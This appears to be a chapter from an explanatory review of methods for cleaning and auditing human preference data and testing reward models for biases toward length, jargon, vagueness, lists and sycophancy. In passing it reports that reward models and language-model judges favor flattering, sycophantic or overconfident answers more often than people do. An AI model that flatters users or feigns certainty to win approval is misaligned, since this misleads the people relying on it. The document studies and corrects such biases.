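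The 64% figure provides weaker support for flipping than the paper suggests. Each column of the table adds up to 100%, so the figure is the share of human mistakes among the problem cases in the group that all eight reward models oppose. Yeh and colleagues describe it as the share of all human mistakes that fall in that group. The problem cases include only pairs on which the new annotators overruled the original label, out of at most 40. Flipping the whole group must therefore reverse some labels that the annotators would have kept.

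The researchers trained Llama-3-8B with DPO on the cleaned data and had GPT-4o compare its answers with those of a model trained on the original data. The new model won or tied on 77% of 100 prompts, a figure that doesn't separate wins from ties. The win-or-tie rate was 71% to 73% with three other training methods. Cleaning with the eight-model committee worked better than cleaning with eight models trained on Anthropic's own data, perhaps because those models had learned some of its errors.

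Accuracy in predicting preferences rose from 72% to 83%, but the researchers appear to have cleaned the test labels too, which would make the test easier. If the original model had been wrong about every flipped label and about half of the deleted ones, cleaning the test labels alone would have raised its accuracy from 72% to about 82%.

Yeh and colleagues also suggest improvements to data collection that do not rely on the reward models being right. Developers could let annotators mark both responses as bad, ask them to recheck a label when every reward model scores the other response higher, and assign more annotators to pairs on which the reward models disagree. Rechecking lets an annotator keep a label that reflects an unusual but considered view.

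### Tracing a label's effect on a trusted set

An influence function estimates how one training label affects a model's performance on a small set of trusted examples. A developer can use it to look for labels that reflect a particular bias. Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, apply the technique to reward models:

influence of label i = −∇L_trusted(θ)ᵀ × H⁻¹ × ∇ℓ_i(θ)

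Here θ stands for the reward model's parameters, ℓ_i is the loss on training pair i, and L_trusted is the total loss on the trusted pairs. ∇ denotes a gradient, the rate at which the loss changes as each parameter increases. H is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss, and measures how sharply that loss rises as the parameters move away from their trained values.

Giving label i slightly more weight would move the parameters in the direction −H⁻¹∇ℓ_i. Multiplying this by the gradient of the loss on the trusted pairs gives the effect on that loss. A positive result means the label makes the reward model worse at predicting the trusted judgments.

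Suppose a reward model has only one parameter, a weight on length, and one response in every pair is one unit longer than the other. Half of the training labels favor the longer response, so the weight is zero and H is 0.25. A training label that favors the longer response has a gradient of −0.5, and a trusted pair whose shorter response is better has a gradient of 0.5. The label's influence on the trusted pair is −0.5 × 4 × (−0.5) = 1, so the label is harmful. A label that favors the shorter response has an influence of −1.

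The procedure for finding biased labels is as follows:

1. Train a reward model on all the labels.
2. Collect trusted pairs in which the better response lacks the suspected feature, such as short answers that are better than long ones.
3. Calculate the gradient for every training and trusted pair.
4. Estimate each training label's influence, and flag those above a chosen threshold.

For a large model, H is too big to invert, so Min and colleagues used an approximation that needs only the gradients. They also compressed each gradient from 160 megabytes to 256 kilobytes. For 100,000 pairs, compression took about 11 hours and the influence calculation then took 92 seconds. The earlier method they built on needed almost 29 hours.

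### Planted errors and natural ones

To measure how well this works, Min and colleagues planted errors in a set of 15,000 pairs from Anthropic's helpfulness data. In one version, they flipped 6.56% of the labels so that the longer response was marked as better. In another, they flipped 4.17% so that the more sycophantic response was marked as better, using language models to rate how much each response flattered or agreed with the user. They trained a Llama-3-8B reward model on each version. The trusted set contained 2,629 pairs for length and 171 for sycophancy.

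In picking out the flipped labels, the method's AUROC (0.5 for guessing) was 0.80 for length and 0.711 for sycophancy. It was about 0.6 for alternatives that measured how unusual a pair looked or how uncertain the reward model was about it. The researchers also compared the method with language models that judged which response was more helpful. At the same rate of false alarms, influence functions caught more of the flipped labels:

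| Compared with | Length bias | Sycophancy bias |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | +5.3 points | +14.8 points |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | +25.6 points | +11.9 points |

An AUROC of 0.80 is too low for automatic correction. It could mean catching 64% of the planted errors while flagging 20% of the other labels. At those rates, the method would flag about 630 planted errors in this dataset, along with about 2,800 other labels. Reversing every flagged label would introduce more errors than it fixed unless many of those other labels were also wrong.

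Planted errors may also be easier to find than natural ones. The researchers created them by flipping labels toward the very feature that the trusted set was designed to expose. To check natural errors, they applied the method to the original labels and had people judge the 100 labels with the most harmful influence on the length set, along with 100 random ones:

| Labels | Wrong | Correct | Tie |
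|---|---|---|---|
| 100 most suspicious | 47 | 38 | 15 |
| 100 random | 13 | 69 | 18 |

The suspicious labels were wrong 3.6 times as often as the random ones, so a human reviewer looking for errors would save a lot of time by starting with them. But flipping all 100 suspicious labels would have corrected 47 and made 38 correct ones wrong.

Some of those 38 correct labels may have looked suspicious because the researchers chose a trusted set in which the better response was always concise. The method therefore penalizes labels that favor a long response, including some where the long response was better. Deleting these labels could teach the reward model to prefer short answers regardless of quality. A more balanced set would reduce this risk, but in the paper's tests, the full validation set was worse for detecting the planted errors than the specialized one.

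A trusted set of 50 pairs was enough to find the planted length errors accurately, but the set must resemble the training data. When Min and colleagues took trusted pairs from HelpSteer2 instead, the AUROC fell to 0.620. They also report that flipping the flagged labels improved the reward model's accuracy on the trusted sets. Because those sets had determined which labels to flip, this doesn't show that the reward model improved overall.

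Influence functions can also help annotators change how they judge. In a simulation using HelpSteer2's attribute ratings, an expert, Alice, labelled 432 pairs and a non-expert, Bob, labelled 8,218. Both saw the same ratings for correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, but Bob weighted them badly. Influence functions identified which of his labels were helpful and which were harmful. Adjusting his weights to fit the helpful labels better than the harmful ones raised his agreement with Alice by 15.8 points. Real annotators might also disagree about how correct a response is, and they would have to work out for themselves what their harmful labels had in common.

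The developer still has to suspect a bias before building a trusted set to detect it, whereas other methods can be used to find what annotators reward without a list made in advance.

### Correcting a model's labels with human ones

When a language model supplies most of the labels, a developer can use a smaller human-labelled sample to estimate how the model's judgments differ from people's. In *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026) subtract this estimated difference from the training loss, without trying to identify which individual labels are wrong.

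A simple average shows how the correction works. Suppose a language model prefers the longer response in 70% of 10,000 pairs. In a representative sample of 500 other pairs, the model prefers the longer response in 71% and people do in 58%. The model overstates people's preference for longer responses by about 13 points, so the corrected estimate for the large dataset is 57%.

The method, debiased DPO (DDPO), applies the same idea to the loss:

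L = (average loss on the large dataset, with AI labels) − (average over the human-labelled pairs of w × [loss with the AI label − loss with the human label])

The weight w accounts for differences between the two sets of responses. For each human-labelled pair, w is the product of two ratios, one for each response. Each ratio is the probability of the response under the model that generated the large dataset, divided by its probability under the model that generated the human-labelled one.

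In the main tests, Xia and colleagues flipped 40% of the labels at random and called the result AI feedback, then restored the correct labels for 20% of the pairs. For Anthropic's data, they also ran a more realistic test in which a small language model acted as the biased judge and a much larger one stood in for people. The two judges agreed on 62.4% of pairs. The table shows win rates at the lower of two randomness settings, as measured by language models:

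| Training | Anthropic's data, random flips | Anthropic's data, weaker model as judge |
|---|---|---|
| DPO on the mixed labels | 55.3% | 72.3% |
| DDPO | 67.1% | 79.1% |
| DPO with the better labels for every pair | 68.0% | 83.7% |

DDPO closed about 92% of the gap between the mixed and better labels when the errors were random flips, but only 60% when the errors came from a weaker model. The second test is closer to the problem DDPO is meant to solve, because a weaker model's errors, unlike random label noise, can favor particular features.

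The published comparisons do not include ordinary DPO trained only on the restored human labels, so they don't show how much the AI labels helped. When estimating a simple average from evenly balanced labels, this kind of correction is less precise than using the human labels alone if AI and human labels disagree on more than a quarter of pairs. They disagreed on about 40% in the main tests and 38% in the more realistic one, though the same threshold may not apply exactly to training a language model.

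Xia and colleagues' theory also indicates that the correction needs fewer human labels when the AI judge's labels rarely differ from people's. The correction treats the human labels as the standard, so it preserves any bias in them, such as a preference for long answers. But because it doesn't change individual labels, it avoids flipping a correct minority label just because most reward models predict the opposite.

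### Cleaning millions of pairs

*Skywork-Reward-V2* combines several of these ideas on a much larger scale. Its developers gathered 40 million preference pairs from more than 40 public sources and kept 26 million. The work had two stages:

1. **Human-guided labelling.** Over eight rounds, people verified a trusted set of labels, and language models labelled a larger set for training a reward model. The developers checked this reward model against the human labels, then searched for more pairs like the ones it got wrong. Language models labelled the new pairs after seeing similar examples that people had judged. This stage covered about 1 million pairs.
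2. **Automatic filtering.** The developers compared the remaining labels with the best reward model from the first stage. They kept labels that it agreed with and sent the others to language models for another judgment. They also used a reward model trained only on human-verified labels as a further check.

Tests from a single round suggest that the filtering needed human judgment. Filtering with language models alone raised the average benchmark score by 0.1 points, compared with 2.3 points for human curation. Showing the models similar human-labelled examples improved their filtering by 0.9 points.

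The improvement also depended on what help the annotators had. The reward model improved by 0.4 points when they saw only the conversation and the two responses, by 1.1 points when they also had guidance written by a language model for each pair, and by 3.2 points when they could use search engines and AI assistants as well. Beforehand, reward models trained on the three groups of pairs had already differed by up to 0.6 points, so the 0.4-point gain may be due to chance.

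In an earlier version of the project, adding 12 million uncleaned pairs did not improve on the starting reward model. But when the developers reversed labels from the 14 million discarded pairs and added them to the training data, the average score of their largest reward model rose from 85.8 to 88.6, and its score on a benchmark of objectively correct answers rose from 83.4% to 87.2%. The benchmark gain is stronger evidence than agreement with another preference model, because whether an answer is correct doesn't depend on whether annotators or reward models like it.

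The automatic stage can still miss biases that the reward model shares with the original annotators. If both prefer confident but inaccurate answers, for example, labels that reflect this preference can pass without another check. The human-verified set could reveal the preference only if it includes pairs in which the confident answer is wrong and the people checking them notice the error. Developers therefore also need to test the finished reward model for bias.

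## Discovering what annotators reward: an audit of seven datasets

Influence functions and BA-DPO can find a bias only if a developer already suspects it. Much of the earlier research on what annotators reward has the same limit. For example, *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2024) checked how well preference scores reflected a set of error types and found that the scores under-represent factuality.

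In *What's In My Human Feedback?* (ICLR 2026), Movva, Milli and colleagues derive the features from the data instead. They apply their method to seven datasets. Three are Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, PRISM and Community Alignment. The other four are LMArena, where visitors to a public website vote between answers from two anonymous models; Reddit comments with their upvotes; the safety dataset PKU-SafeRLHF; and the preference data for Tulu 3, an open language model.

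### From pairs of responses to named features

The method starts with text embeddings, lists of numbers that represent what a text means. Texts with similar content get similar numbers. Movva and colleagues used an OpenAI model that produces 1,536 numbers per response, and subtracted response B's numbers from response A's. The result represents how the two responses differ, but its individual numbers have no obvious meaning.

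To split this difference into a few features, they trained a sparse autoencoder. This is a small neural network that rewrites its input as a list of values, most of them zero, and then reconstructs the input from that list:

z = keep-largest(W_enc × [e(A) − e(B)])

reconstruction = W_dec × z

e(A) and e(B) are the embeddings, and z is the list of values. W_enc and W_dec are tables of weights, trained to make the reconstruction as close as possible to the original difference. The researchers allowed 32 features per dataset and kept an average of four per pair, setting the rest to zero. With so few values available, the network reconstructs the differences most accurately if each feature stands for a difference that recurs across many pairs.

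A positive value means response A shows the feature more, and a negative value means B does. Suppose a user asks whether a hot dog is a sandwich. A uses emojis and replies that it depends on individual beliefs, while B plainly says yes. The pair might get positive values for emojis and for considering both sides, and zero for nearly every other feature.

At this point the features have no names. To name one, the researchers showed GPT-5 five pairs with high values and asked what distinguished the responses. They repeated this with different pairs to get five candidate descriptions. A smaller model then judged which response in each of 300 other pairs better fitted each description. The researchers chose the description whose judgments correlated best with the feature's values, and dropped the feature if that correlation was not statistically significant. On average, they kept 19.6 of the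 32 features. When they replaced the autoencoder with the 32 most variable numbers in the embedding differences, they kept only 12.7.

The annotators' labels come in only at the last step, a logistic regression for each feature:

P(A is preferred) = σ(α + β × z + γ × [difference in words])

The weight β shows how strongly the feature predicts the choice between responses of equal length.

Movva and colleagues report the results as changes in win rate, which are easy to misread. Each figure is response A's predicted win rate when A shows the feature more, minus its predicted win rate when response B does. Because they randomized the order of the responses, if responses with the feature win a share p of comparisons, the reported change is about p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1. A change of −31% means that responses with the feature win about 35% of the time, not 19%.

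### What a dataset can measure

A dataset can measure a preference only if its paired responses differ on the relevant feature. Movva and colleagues call such features measurable preferences. Expressed preferences are the features that predict which response annotators chose.

If, for example, both responses in every pair are secular, a reward model's weight w on religious content adds w × (0 − 0) = 0 to the difference between their scores. Every value of w then predicts the same choices, so neither more labels nor better agreement among annotators would reveal a preference for religious responses. The reward model must still score any religious response the language model writes during reinforcement learning, even though no annotator's choice has shaped that score.

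PRISM and Community Alignment show how much the differences between responses depend on how developers generate them. Both projects gave annotators the same instruction, to start conversations about values. PRISM drew its responses independently from 21 models, and they differed mostly in style, tone and whether the model engaged with the question. Community Alignment instructed one model to write diverse responses, and these differed more in content, such as whether they recommended luxury or discussed social justice.

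A developer can run this part of the analysis before paying for any labels. If no feature separates religious responses from secular ones, the developer could generate more varied responses first.

### How much of the signal the features recover

For comparison, Movva and colleagues trained an ordinary reward model on each dataset. They measured both approaches by AUROC, where 0.5 is guessing:

| Dataset | Reward model | 32 features | Share of the reward model's gain over guessing |
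|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena | 0.716 | 0.700 | 93% |
| PRISM | 0.722 | 0.671 | 77% |
| Community Alignment | 0.769 | 0.687 | 70% |
| Reddit | 0.833 | 0.717 | 65% |
| Anthropic | 0.789 | 0.587 | 30% |

The average share is 67%, which is high for a method that describes each pair with about four values. But the calculation appears to use all 32 features, including those without a reliable description, so the share that a person could understand is probably lower.

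The features explain little of what the reward model learned from Anthropic's data. Much of the shortfall arises before the autoencoder, since a regression on the full embeddings reaches only 0.647. Including interactions between the prompt and the response raises that to 0.674. In these conversations, whether a response is good may depend heavily on what the user asked.

Community Alignment's written justifications provided a separate check. In a sample of 5,000, 60.4% mentioned something related to at least one of the pair's active features, compared with 33.3% for randomly chosen inactive ones. A language model did the matching without regard to direction, so a justification that praised a discussion of AI would match the feature "does not discuss AI". The features therefore often concern things annotators noticed, but this check does not show that the method identified their preferences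 correctly.

Movva and colleagues also compared their method with Inverse Constitutional AI, in which a language model proposes principles that explain individual choices. Across five datasets, 43 of their method's top 50 features significantly predicted the labels, compared with 28 of the top 50 from Inverse Constitutional AI. Inverse Constitutional AI also didn't detect LMArena voters' preference for unsafe responses. But it found broader principles and did slightly better on PKU-SafeRLHF, so a developer might want to use both.

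### The same feature can win in one dataset and lose in another

These are some of the features the method found:

| Dataset | Feature | Reported change in win rate | Approximate win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | Informal language or slang | +7% | 54% |
| Reddit | A joke or one-liner instead of detailed guidance | +3% | 52% |
| Anthropic | Neutral tone without profanity | +14% | 57% |
| Anthropic | Uncertainty or deflection instead of a direct answer | −14% | 43% |
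| PRISM | Neutral, formal tone | +9% | 55% |
| PRISM | Declining to give an opinion on a controversial topic | −14% | 43% |
| LMArena | Headings, lists and bold text | +19% | 60% |
| LMArena | Refusing the request | −31% | 35% |
| Community Alignment | Emphasis on sustainability | −34% | 33% |
| Community Alignment | Prose instead of lists | −48% | 26% |

Each dataset has its own autoencoder, so features don't correspond exactly across datasets. To compare datasets directly, the researchers chose 12 general features and had a language model judge which response in each of 10,000 pairs per dataset showed more of each feature. Reddit users favored jokes and informality, and LMArena voters leaned the same way, but the annotators for Anthropic and PRISM did not. Reddit users also favored responses that took a critical stance, which Community Alignment's annotators tended to reject.

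These results could have arisen even if Reddit users and paid annotators had the same sense of humor. People wrote the Reddit comments, and their jokes may have been better than those of Anthropic's early models. Reddit users also vote on comments they read for fun, whereas Anthropic's workers had asked for help with a task.

The conflict still matters because developers often combine datasets. If one dataset rewards jokes and another penalizes them, the two effects may cancel out, or the reward model may learn to favor jokes only when a prompt looks like a Reddit post. Movva and colleagues warn that such mixtures could influence a language model in unexpected ways, but they did not train one to test this.

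### Votes against refusals on LMArena

Refusing a request had the largest effect of any feature on LMArena. In the pairs with the highest values for this feature, one response correctly refused a toxic request while the other often produced unsafe content. Voters overwhelmingly chose the unsafe response. They also voted against responses that avoided sexual content (−14%). That effect did not change when the researchers removed every pair containing an explicit refusal, so a dislike of refusals can't fully explain it.

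The datasets built for safety showed the opposite pattern. Complying with a violent or illegal request lowered the win rate by 14% in Anthropic's data, and complying with a harmful one lowered it by 34% in PKU-SafeRLHF. Anthropic's harmlessness labels partly reflect its instructions to look for harm, whereas LMArena's voters chose the answer they liked.

To test whether the votes against refusals affected training, the researchers took up to 1,000 pairs with the highest values for this feature and swapped the chosen and rejected responses. They trained reward models based on Llama-3.2-3B, one on the original votes and the others on altered votes. They then tested the models on RewardBench 2, a harder successor to RewardBench on which random guessing scores 25%.

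The reward model trained on the original votes got 8.9% of the safety items right, so far below chance that it must have learned to prefer the wrong responses. Flipping 1,000 labels raised its safety accuracy to 46.2%, a gain of about 37 percentage points, which the paper's abstract reports as 37%. Accuracy on everything else, including math and instruction following, stayed within the original model's 95% confidence interval, so any general loss was too small to detect.

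This is a large effect from relatively few labels, since the two LMArena releases contained about 240,000 comparisons before filtering. But the improved reward model still got more than half of the safety items wrong, and the researchers did not use it to train a language model. They report only one overall safety figure. Separate figures for harmful and harmless requests would show whether the reward model had learned to favor refusals too broadly.

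The experiment also does not show that relabeling requires an autoencoder. A developer who already knows that voters dislike refusals could use an ordinary language model to search for refusals of harmful requests, and the paper does not compare the two approaches. The autoencoder helped more clearly by finding the pattern without anyone having to suspect it first.

LMArena's votes also determine a public ranking of models, so the researchers recalculated the ratings with the flipped labels. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 points and overtook Gemini 1.5 Pro. Under the usual rating formula, a gain of that size raises an expected win rate of 50% to about 66%. The ratings of 16 of the 30 models changed by at least 50 points.

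### Approximate descriptions and correlated features

A feature's description is only a rough guide to what the feature detects. The average correlation between features and their descriptions was 0.33, which corresponds to about 11% of the variation in a feature's values. With 300 pairs and 32 features, a correlation of about 0.18 counts as significant. Some of the mismatch may come from errors by the model that judged the pairs.

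The refusal feature, for example, was active in 16% of LMArena pairs, but a language model used to look for explicit refusals found them in only 8.8%. So in at least 45% of the pairs where the feature was active, neither response explicitly refused. Flipping the labels of only the pairs with the highest feature values reduces the risk of relabeling the wrong ones.

On Reddit, the feature "provides long, detailed explanation or personal anecdote" had a change of +29%, while "provides detailed multi-sentence responses with explanations" had a change of −10%. The descriptions sound almost the same, so they must be missing whatever distinguishes the two features. Movva and colleagues recommend treating descriptions as a starting point and reading pairs with a range of feature values.

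Even an accurate description of what annotators chose may not identify the reason, because the regressions control for length but not for anything else that tends to accompany a feature. In Community Alignment, responses that emphasized sustainability did badly, although 75% of the annotators described themselves as politically center or left. The examples suggest that the responses did badly because users hadn't asked about sustainability, rather than because annotators were hostile to environmentalism. For instance, a user who asked for stylish outfits for a formal event got a response about renting clothes and thrift shopping.

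Suppose half of the responses that mention sustainability go off topic in this way and win 16% of comparisons, while the other half win 50%. Together they win 33%, which the method would report as −34%, even though no annotator objects to sustainability. A reward model trained on these choices could still learn to penalize mentions of sustainability, even when users ask about it.

Changing one feature of a response while keeping the rest the same would help separate these explanations. *RewardExplainer* (2026) uses such edits to explain reward models' preferences, measuring how each edit changes the score. It also rewrites rejected responses to include the biases it has found, creating new training data that discourages them.

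The method is unlikely to detect some biases. It analyzes only the responses, so it can't easily identify answers that agree with a user's mistaken belief. None of the published descriptions mentions sycophancy, although a few come close, such as "gives an unequivocal yes" in PRISM. The researchers also removed questions with objectively correct answers, because embeddings are unlikely to capture correctness. The audit would therefore miss a preference for confident but wrong answers to math problems.

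The limit of 32 features also leaves out rarer differences. On Community Alignment, 24 of the 32 features were distinct and reliably described, compared with 72 of 128 in a larger set. The larger set was more repetitive and did not improve predictions, but a developer looking for an uncommon bias might still prefer it.

### Who decides what counts as a bias

The method can show that LMArena voters dislike refusals, but not whether they are wrong to. Movva and colleagues call these votes misaligned, and in many cases few developers would disagree. In one less clear example, a user asked for an interview with a plane-crash survivor who had apparently eaten the other passengers. Voters preferred a response that played along with the dark joke over one that refused because of "implied harmful acts". A company that makes software for novelists might side with the voters. Flipping this label replaces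 the voter's preference with the developer's policy rather than correcting a mistake.

The paper leaves such decisions to developers, and offers a way to see which preferences are shared and which divide annotators. Community Alignment includes annotator identities, so the researchers could give each annotator a separate weight for each feature:

P(annotator a prefers A) = σ(α + β_a × z + γ × [difference in words]), with β_a ~ N(β, τ²)

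β is the average weight and τ measures how much annotators differ. Annotators differed most over the use of prose instead of lists (β = −0.37, τ = 0.42). Most preferred lists, but the researchers estimate that 18% preferred prose. For emphasis on sustainability, β was −0.28 and τ was 0.22, which implies that about 10% of annotators favored it.

The researchers then personalized only the preference for prose or lists, because they considered it low-risk. They estimated an average model from annotators with fewer than 100 annotations, then adjusted that one weight for each of the others, using up to 16 of their conversations. This improved predictions of those annotators' other choices by up to 1.1% in AUROC. The gain is small, but because only one weight changes, the developer knows exactly what the personalization affects. Methods that adapt the whole model may predict better, but they could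 also learn a user's politics and give only answers the user agrees with. Attitudes toward sustainability varied with annotators' politics, so personalizing that feature would carry some of this risk.

Annotator-specific weights can't show whether the average preference is itself a bias. Ferrara and colleagues proved for BA-DPO that we can learn from labels how annotators differ, but not how much of a shared preference is legitimate. If every annotator favored lists equally, τ would be zero and there would be nothing to personalize, whether the lists helped readers or only looked thorough.

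## Testing reward models for known biases: Flattery, Fluff, and Fog

Movva and colleagues' audit shows which features annotators favored. A developer also needs to know whether the reward model learned to favor them, and whether people would agree with its choices. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tested this for five features common in language models' writing by changing one feature of a response at a time. They then searched the training data for the source of the biases they found.

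### Changing one feature at a time

| Feature | What the rewritten response does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Adds words without adding substance | Pads a one-line answer about the benefits of exercise |
| Structure | Turns prose into a list | Numbers the benefits |
| Jargon | Uses technical terms the reader doesn't need | Writes "hemodynamic homeostasis" instead of healthy blood pressure |
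| Sycophancy | Agrees with or flatters the user | Praises the user's insightful question |
| Vagueness | Mentions many points without developing any | Claims that exercise "supports health" |

Each feature had 100 questions. The questions for length, structure and jargon came from Chatbot Arena, later renamed LMArena. The sycophancy questions expressed an opinion, for example that modern art is lazy. The vagueness questions were about research on language technology, where a vague answer is clearly a flaw.

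GPT-4o wrote and rewrote the responses, but a rewrite usually changes more than the intended feature. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this in *RATE* by measuring whether starting with a vowel affected a film review's score. The vowel shouldn't matter, but they had added typos to the reviews that started with one. When they asked GPT-4o to change the opening of one such review, it corrected the typos too, and the score rose from −7.6 to −5.6. Comparing the original with the rewrite would suggest that the vowel had lowered the score by 2 points.

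To solve this, they rewrite the response a second time, restoring the feature, and compare the two rewrites. The second rewrite started with a vowel again but had no typos. Both rewrites scored −5.6, so the estimated effect of the vowel was zero.

Bharadwaj and colleagues used this method, which gives the right answer on average if the unintended changes are equally likely in both directions and affect the score independently of the feature. Their vagueness pairs may not meet the first condition. In the published example, the vague answer has eight labeled points while the specific one is in prose, so a reward model that favors lists could appear to favor vagueness.

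### How often reward models went against people

Bharadwaj and colleagues tested four reward models trained on an earlier dataset from the developers of Skywork-Reward-V2. Three people judged each pair of responses. On average, the reward models' preferences differed from the human majority's in 39.4% of evaluations.

| Feature | Reward models choose the version with the feature | People choose it | Reward models go against the majority | Expected if the choices were unrelated |
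|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structure | 89.5% | About the same | 12.6% | 19% |
| Length | 60.1% | 33.7% | Under 44% | 53% |
| Jargon | 47.5% | 20.9% | Over 50% | 49% |
| Vagueness | About 61% | – | Over 50% | – |
| Sycophancy | Less often than people | About 50% | 40.6% | 50% |

The paper gives no exact rate of disagreement for length, but the average implies that it was under 44%. The last column is calculated from the first two: for jargon, it is 0.475 × 0.791 + 0.525 × 0.209, or 49%. The reward models' choices on jargon therefore matched people's no better than unrelated choices would have. Disagreement about structure was low mainly because both people and reward models nearly always chose the list.

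The 39.4% applies only to pairs designed to differ in little except the tested feature, so it is not a general error rate. People also found many of these pairs hard to judge. The paper's measure of agreement counts a unanimous vote as 1 and a two-to-one vote as two-thirds. Three people flipping coins would average 75%, and the judges scored 71.9% on length and 74.1% on sycophancy. The majority's choice on any one of those pairs is therefore weak evidence, so even an excellent reward model would often disagree with it. The overall rates are more informative. People chose the longer version in only 30 of 89 pairs, which is unlikely to be due to chance.

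Agreement was highest for vagueness, at 85.7%, but there the three judges were the researchers themselves, who knew what the study was testing.

When used as judges, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet chose the sycophantic version about 75–85% of the time, while people chose it about 50% of the time. A developer who used one of these models to correct human labels could introduce a preference for flattery that the annotators didn't have.

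### From an imbalance in the data to a bias in the score

Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 pairs of responses from the reward models' training data to find the source of the biases. Annotators had chosen the structured response 65.5% of the time when only one was structured, and the response with jargon 54.4% of the time when only one contained it.

If the responses differed in no other way, a Bradley–Terry reward model would learn to add log(0.655/0.345), or 0.64, for structure and 0.176 for jargon. With a β of 0.05, even the small bonus for jargon would cause ideal training to multiply the odds of a jargon-laden answer by about 34.

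On the rewritten pairs, the reward models chose jargon 47.5% of the time, closer to the training annotators' 54.4% than to the new judges' 20.9%, so they may have learned their training data fairly accurately. In ordinary responses, jargon can accompany real expertise, and an annotator may choose the response for its expertise. GPT-4o's rewrites added jargon without adding expertise. Bharadwaj and colleagues also suggest that people notice a feature more when it is the main difference between two responses.

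Across the five features, the average correlation between having more of a feature and being preferred was +0.36 for the reward models and −0.12 for people. The paper describes the features as nearly three times as predictive of the models' preferences as of people's, but this compares only the sizes of the correlations, which have opposite signs.

The imbalance only partly explains these preferences. The paper gives selection rates only for structure and jargon, so it is less clear where the preference for length and vagueness comes from. Training reward models on several versions of the same data, each with a different imbalance, would be a firmer test.

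### Adding pairs in which the feature loses

The remedy adds new pairs to the training data:

1. Find training pairs in which neither response has the feature.
2. Have GPT-4o add the feature to the rejected response.
3. Create a new pair in which the original chosen response beats this altered one.
4. Train the existing reward model further on 500 to 1,000 such pairs. For structure and jargon, include 250 ordinary examples as well.

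Suppose the reward model scores two plain answers about exercise at 1.0 (chosen) and 0.6 (rejected), and adds 0.8 for jargon. Training on this pair can't correct the bonus, because neither answer contains jargon. Once GPT-4o adds jargon to the rejected answer, that answer scores 1.4 and beats the chosen one.

The reward model now gives the chosen answer a probability of σ(1.0 − 1.4), or 40%. Training lowers the bonus in proportion to the remaining 60%. With a step size of 0.5, and only the bonus free to change, the first step lowers it by 0.30:

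| Training steps | Bonus for jargon | Score of the rejected answer with jargon | Probability that the chosen answer wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 1.40 | 40% |
| 1 | 0.50 | 1.10 | 47% |
| 2 | 0.24 | 0.84 | 54% |
| 3 | 0.01 | 0.61 | 60% |
| 4 | −0.19 | 0.41 | 64% |

The bonus for jargon is almost gone after three training steps, and the fourth turns it into a penalty. The loss keeps falling as the gap between the two answers' scores widens. Because the answer with jargon loses in every added pair, the reward model can't learn from these pairs when technical language is appropriate. A developer has to stop training early or include other pairs in which the answer with jargon is better.

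The measured changes, in percentage points, were:

| Feature | How often reward models choose it | Disagreement with the human majority | 95% confidence interval for disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 | −22.7 | −36.0 to −9.4 |
| Jargon | −25.8 | −17.0 | −31.1 to −2.9 |
| Length | −15.2 | −3.4 | −17.8 to 11.0 |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 | +3.8 | −11.0 to 18.7 |
| Structure | −10.0 | +4.7 | −5.4 to 14.9 |

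Average disagreement fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, but only the improvements for vagueness and jargon are clearly distinguishable from chance. For length, the rate at which reward models chose the longer response moved closer to people's, but their choices on individual pairs matched the majority hardly any better. The reward models had not chosen structured or sycophantic responses more often than people did, so the added pairs for those two features were unnecessary. Comparing reward models with people first would have shown this.

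Scores on RewardBench, the general benchmark, barely changed. Correcting the biases toward length, jargon and vagueness together lowered them by about 0.9% on average. Bharadwaj and colleagues acknowledge that RewardBench is a coarse measure of usefulness, and they did not train a language model with the corrected reward models.

### Biases in newer reward models

Better data has not eliminated these problems. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested three reward models from Skywork-Reward-V2, one from the Allen Institute for AI, and an older one based on the DeBERTa model.

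The length test used grade-school math problems, whose answers can be longer without being more correct. The table shows how often each reward model scored a correct answer above a wrong one. The concise correct answers averaged 171 words, the verbose ones 477 and the wrong ones 184.

| Reward model | Concise correct answer | Verbose correct answer | Verbose correct answer, after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
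| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | 46.6% |
| Allen Institute, Llama 8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 75.5% |
| Skywork, Llama 8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 69.8% |
| Skywork, Qwen 8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 81.4% |
| Skywork, Qwen 0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 75.9% |

The oldest model preferred long answers so strongly that it did well only when the correct answer was the longer one. The four newer models were biased against long answers. Fein and colleagues attribute this to training data that developers had curated to remove a preference for length. The newer models may also have scored the verbose answers lower partly because their explanations were worse, since an 8B model wrote them in a single rewrite.

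All five reward models also penalized expressions of uncertainty. When the correct answer began with an admission of not being entirely sure, they ranked it above a wrong answer 22.6 percentage points less often on average. Training on these scores would reward a language model for sounding certain. The position of the correct option in a list also affected scores. The older model favored the last option, while the newer ones generally favored the first over the last.

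### Removing a direction from the representation

Fein and colleagues' correction needs no retraining. Before a reward model gives its score, it represents the prompt and response as a long list of numbers, h. The researchers averaged h over examples with a feature, such as verbose answers, and subtracted the average over examples without it. Scaling this difference to length 1 gives a direction p. The correction removes the part of h that lies along p:

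h_corrected = h − α(p · h)p

p · h measures how much of the feature the representation contains, and α sets how much of it to remove. Suppose h is (3, 4), p is (1, 0), and the last layer calculates the score as 0.2 times the first number of h plus 0.5 times the second. The original score is 2.6. With α at 1, h becomes (0, 4) and the score falls to 2.0. If the last layer is linear, as here, the correction is equivalent to subtracting a penalty or adding a bonus based on the reward model's internal estimate of the feature.

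This worked well for uncertainty, where the average loss of 22.6 points almost disappeared. It also narrowed the gap between concise and verbose answers, though the change was not statistically significant for the Llama-based Skywork model. Its effect on position bias varied between models.

Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell from 70.1% to 69.3% when the researchers removed the length direction, and fell by the same amount when they removed length, position and uncertainty together. They report that no corrected model did significantly worse than the original, but their test allowed a loss of up to 5 points, which is about the spread among the five leading reward models.

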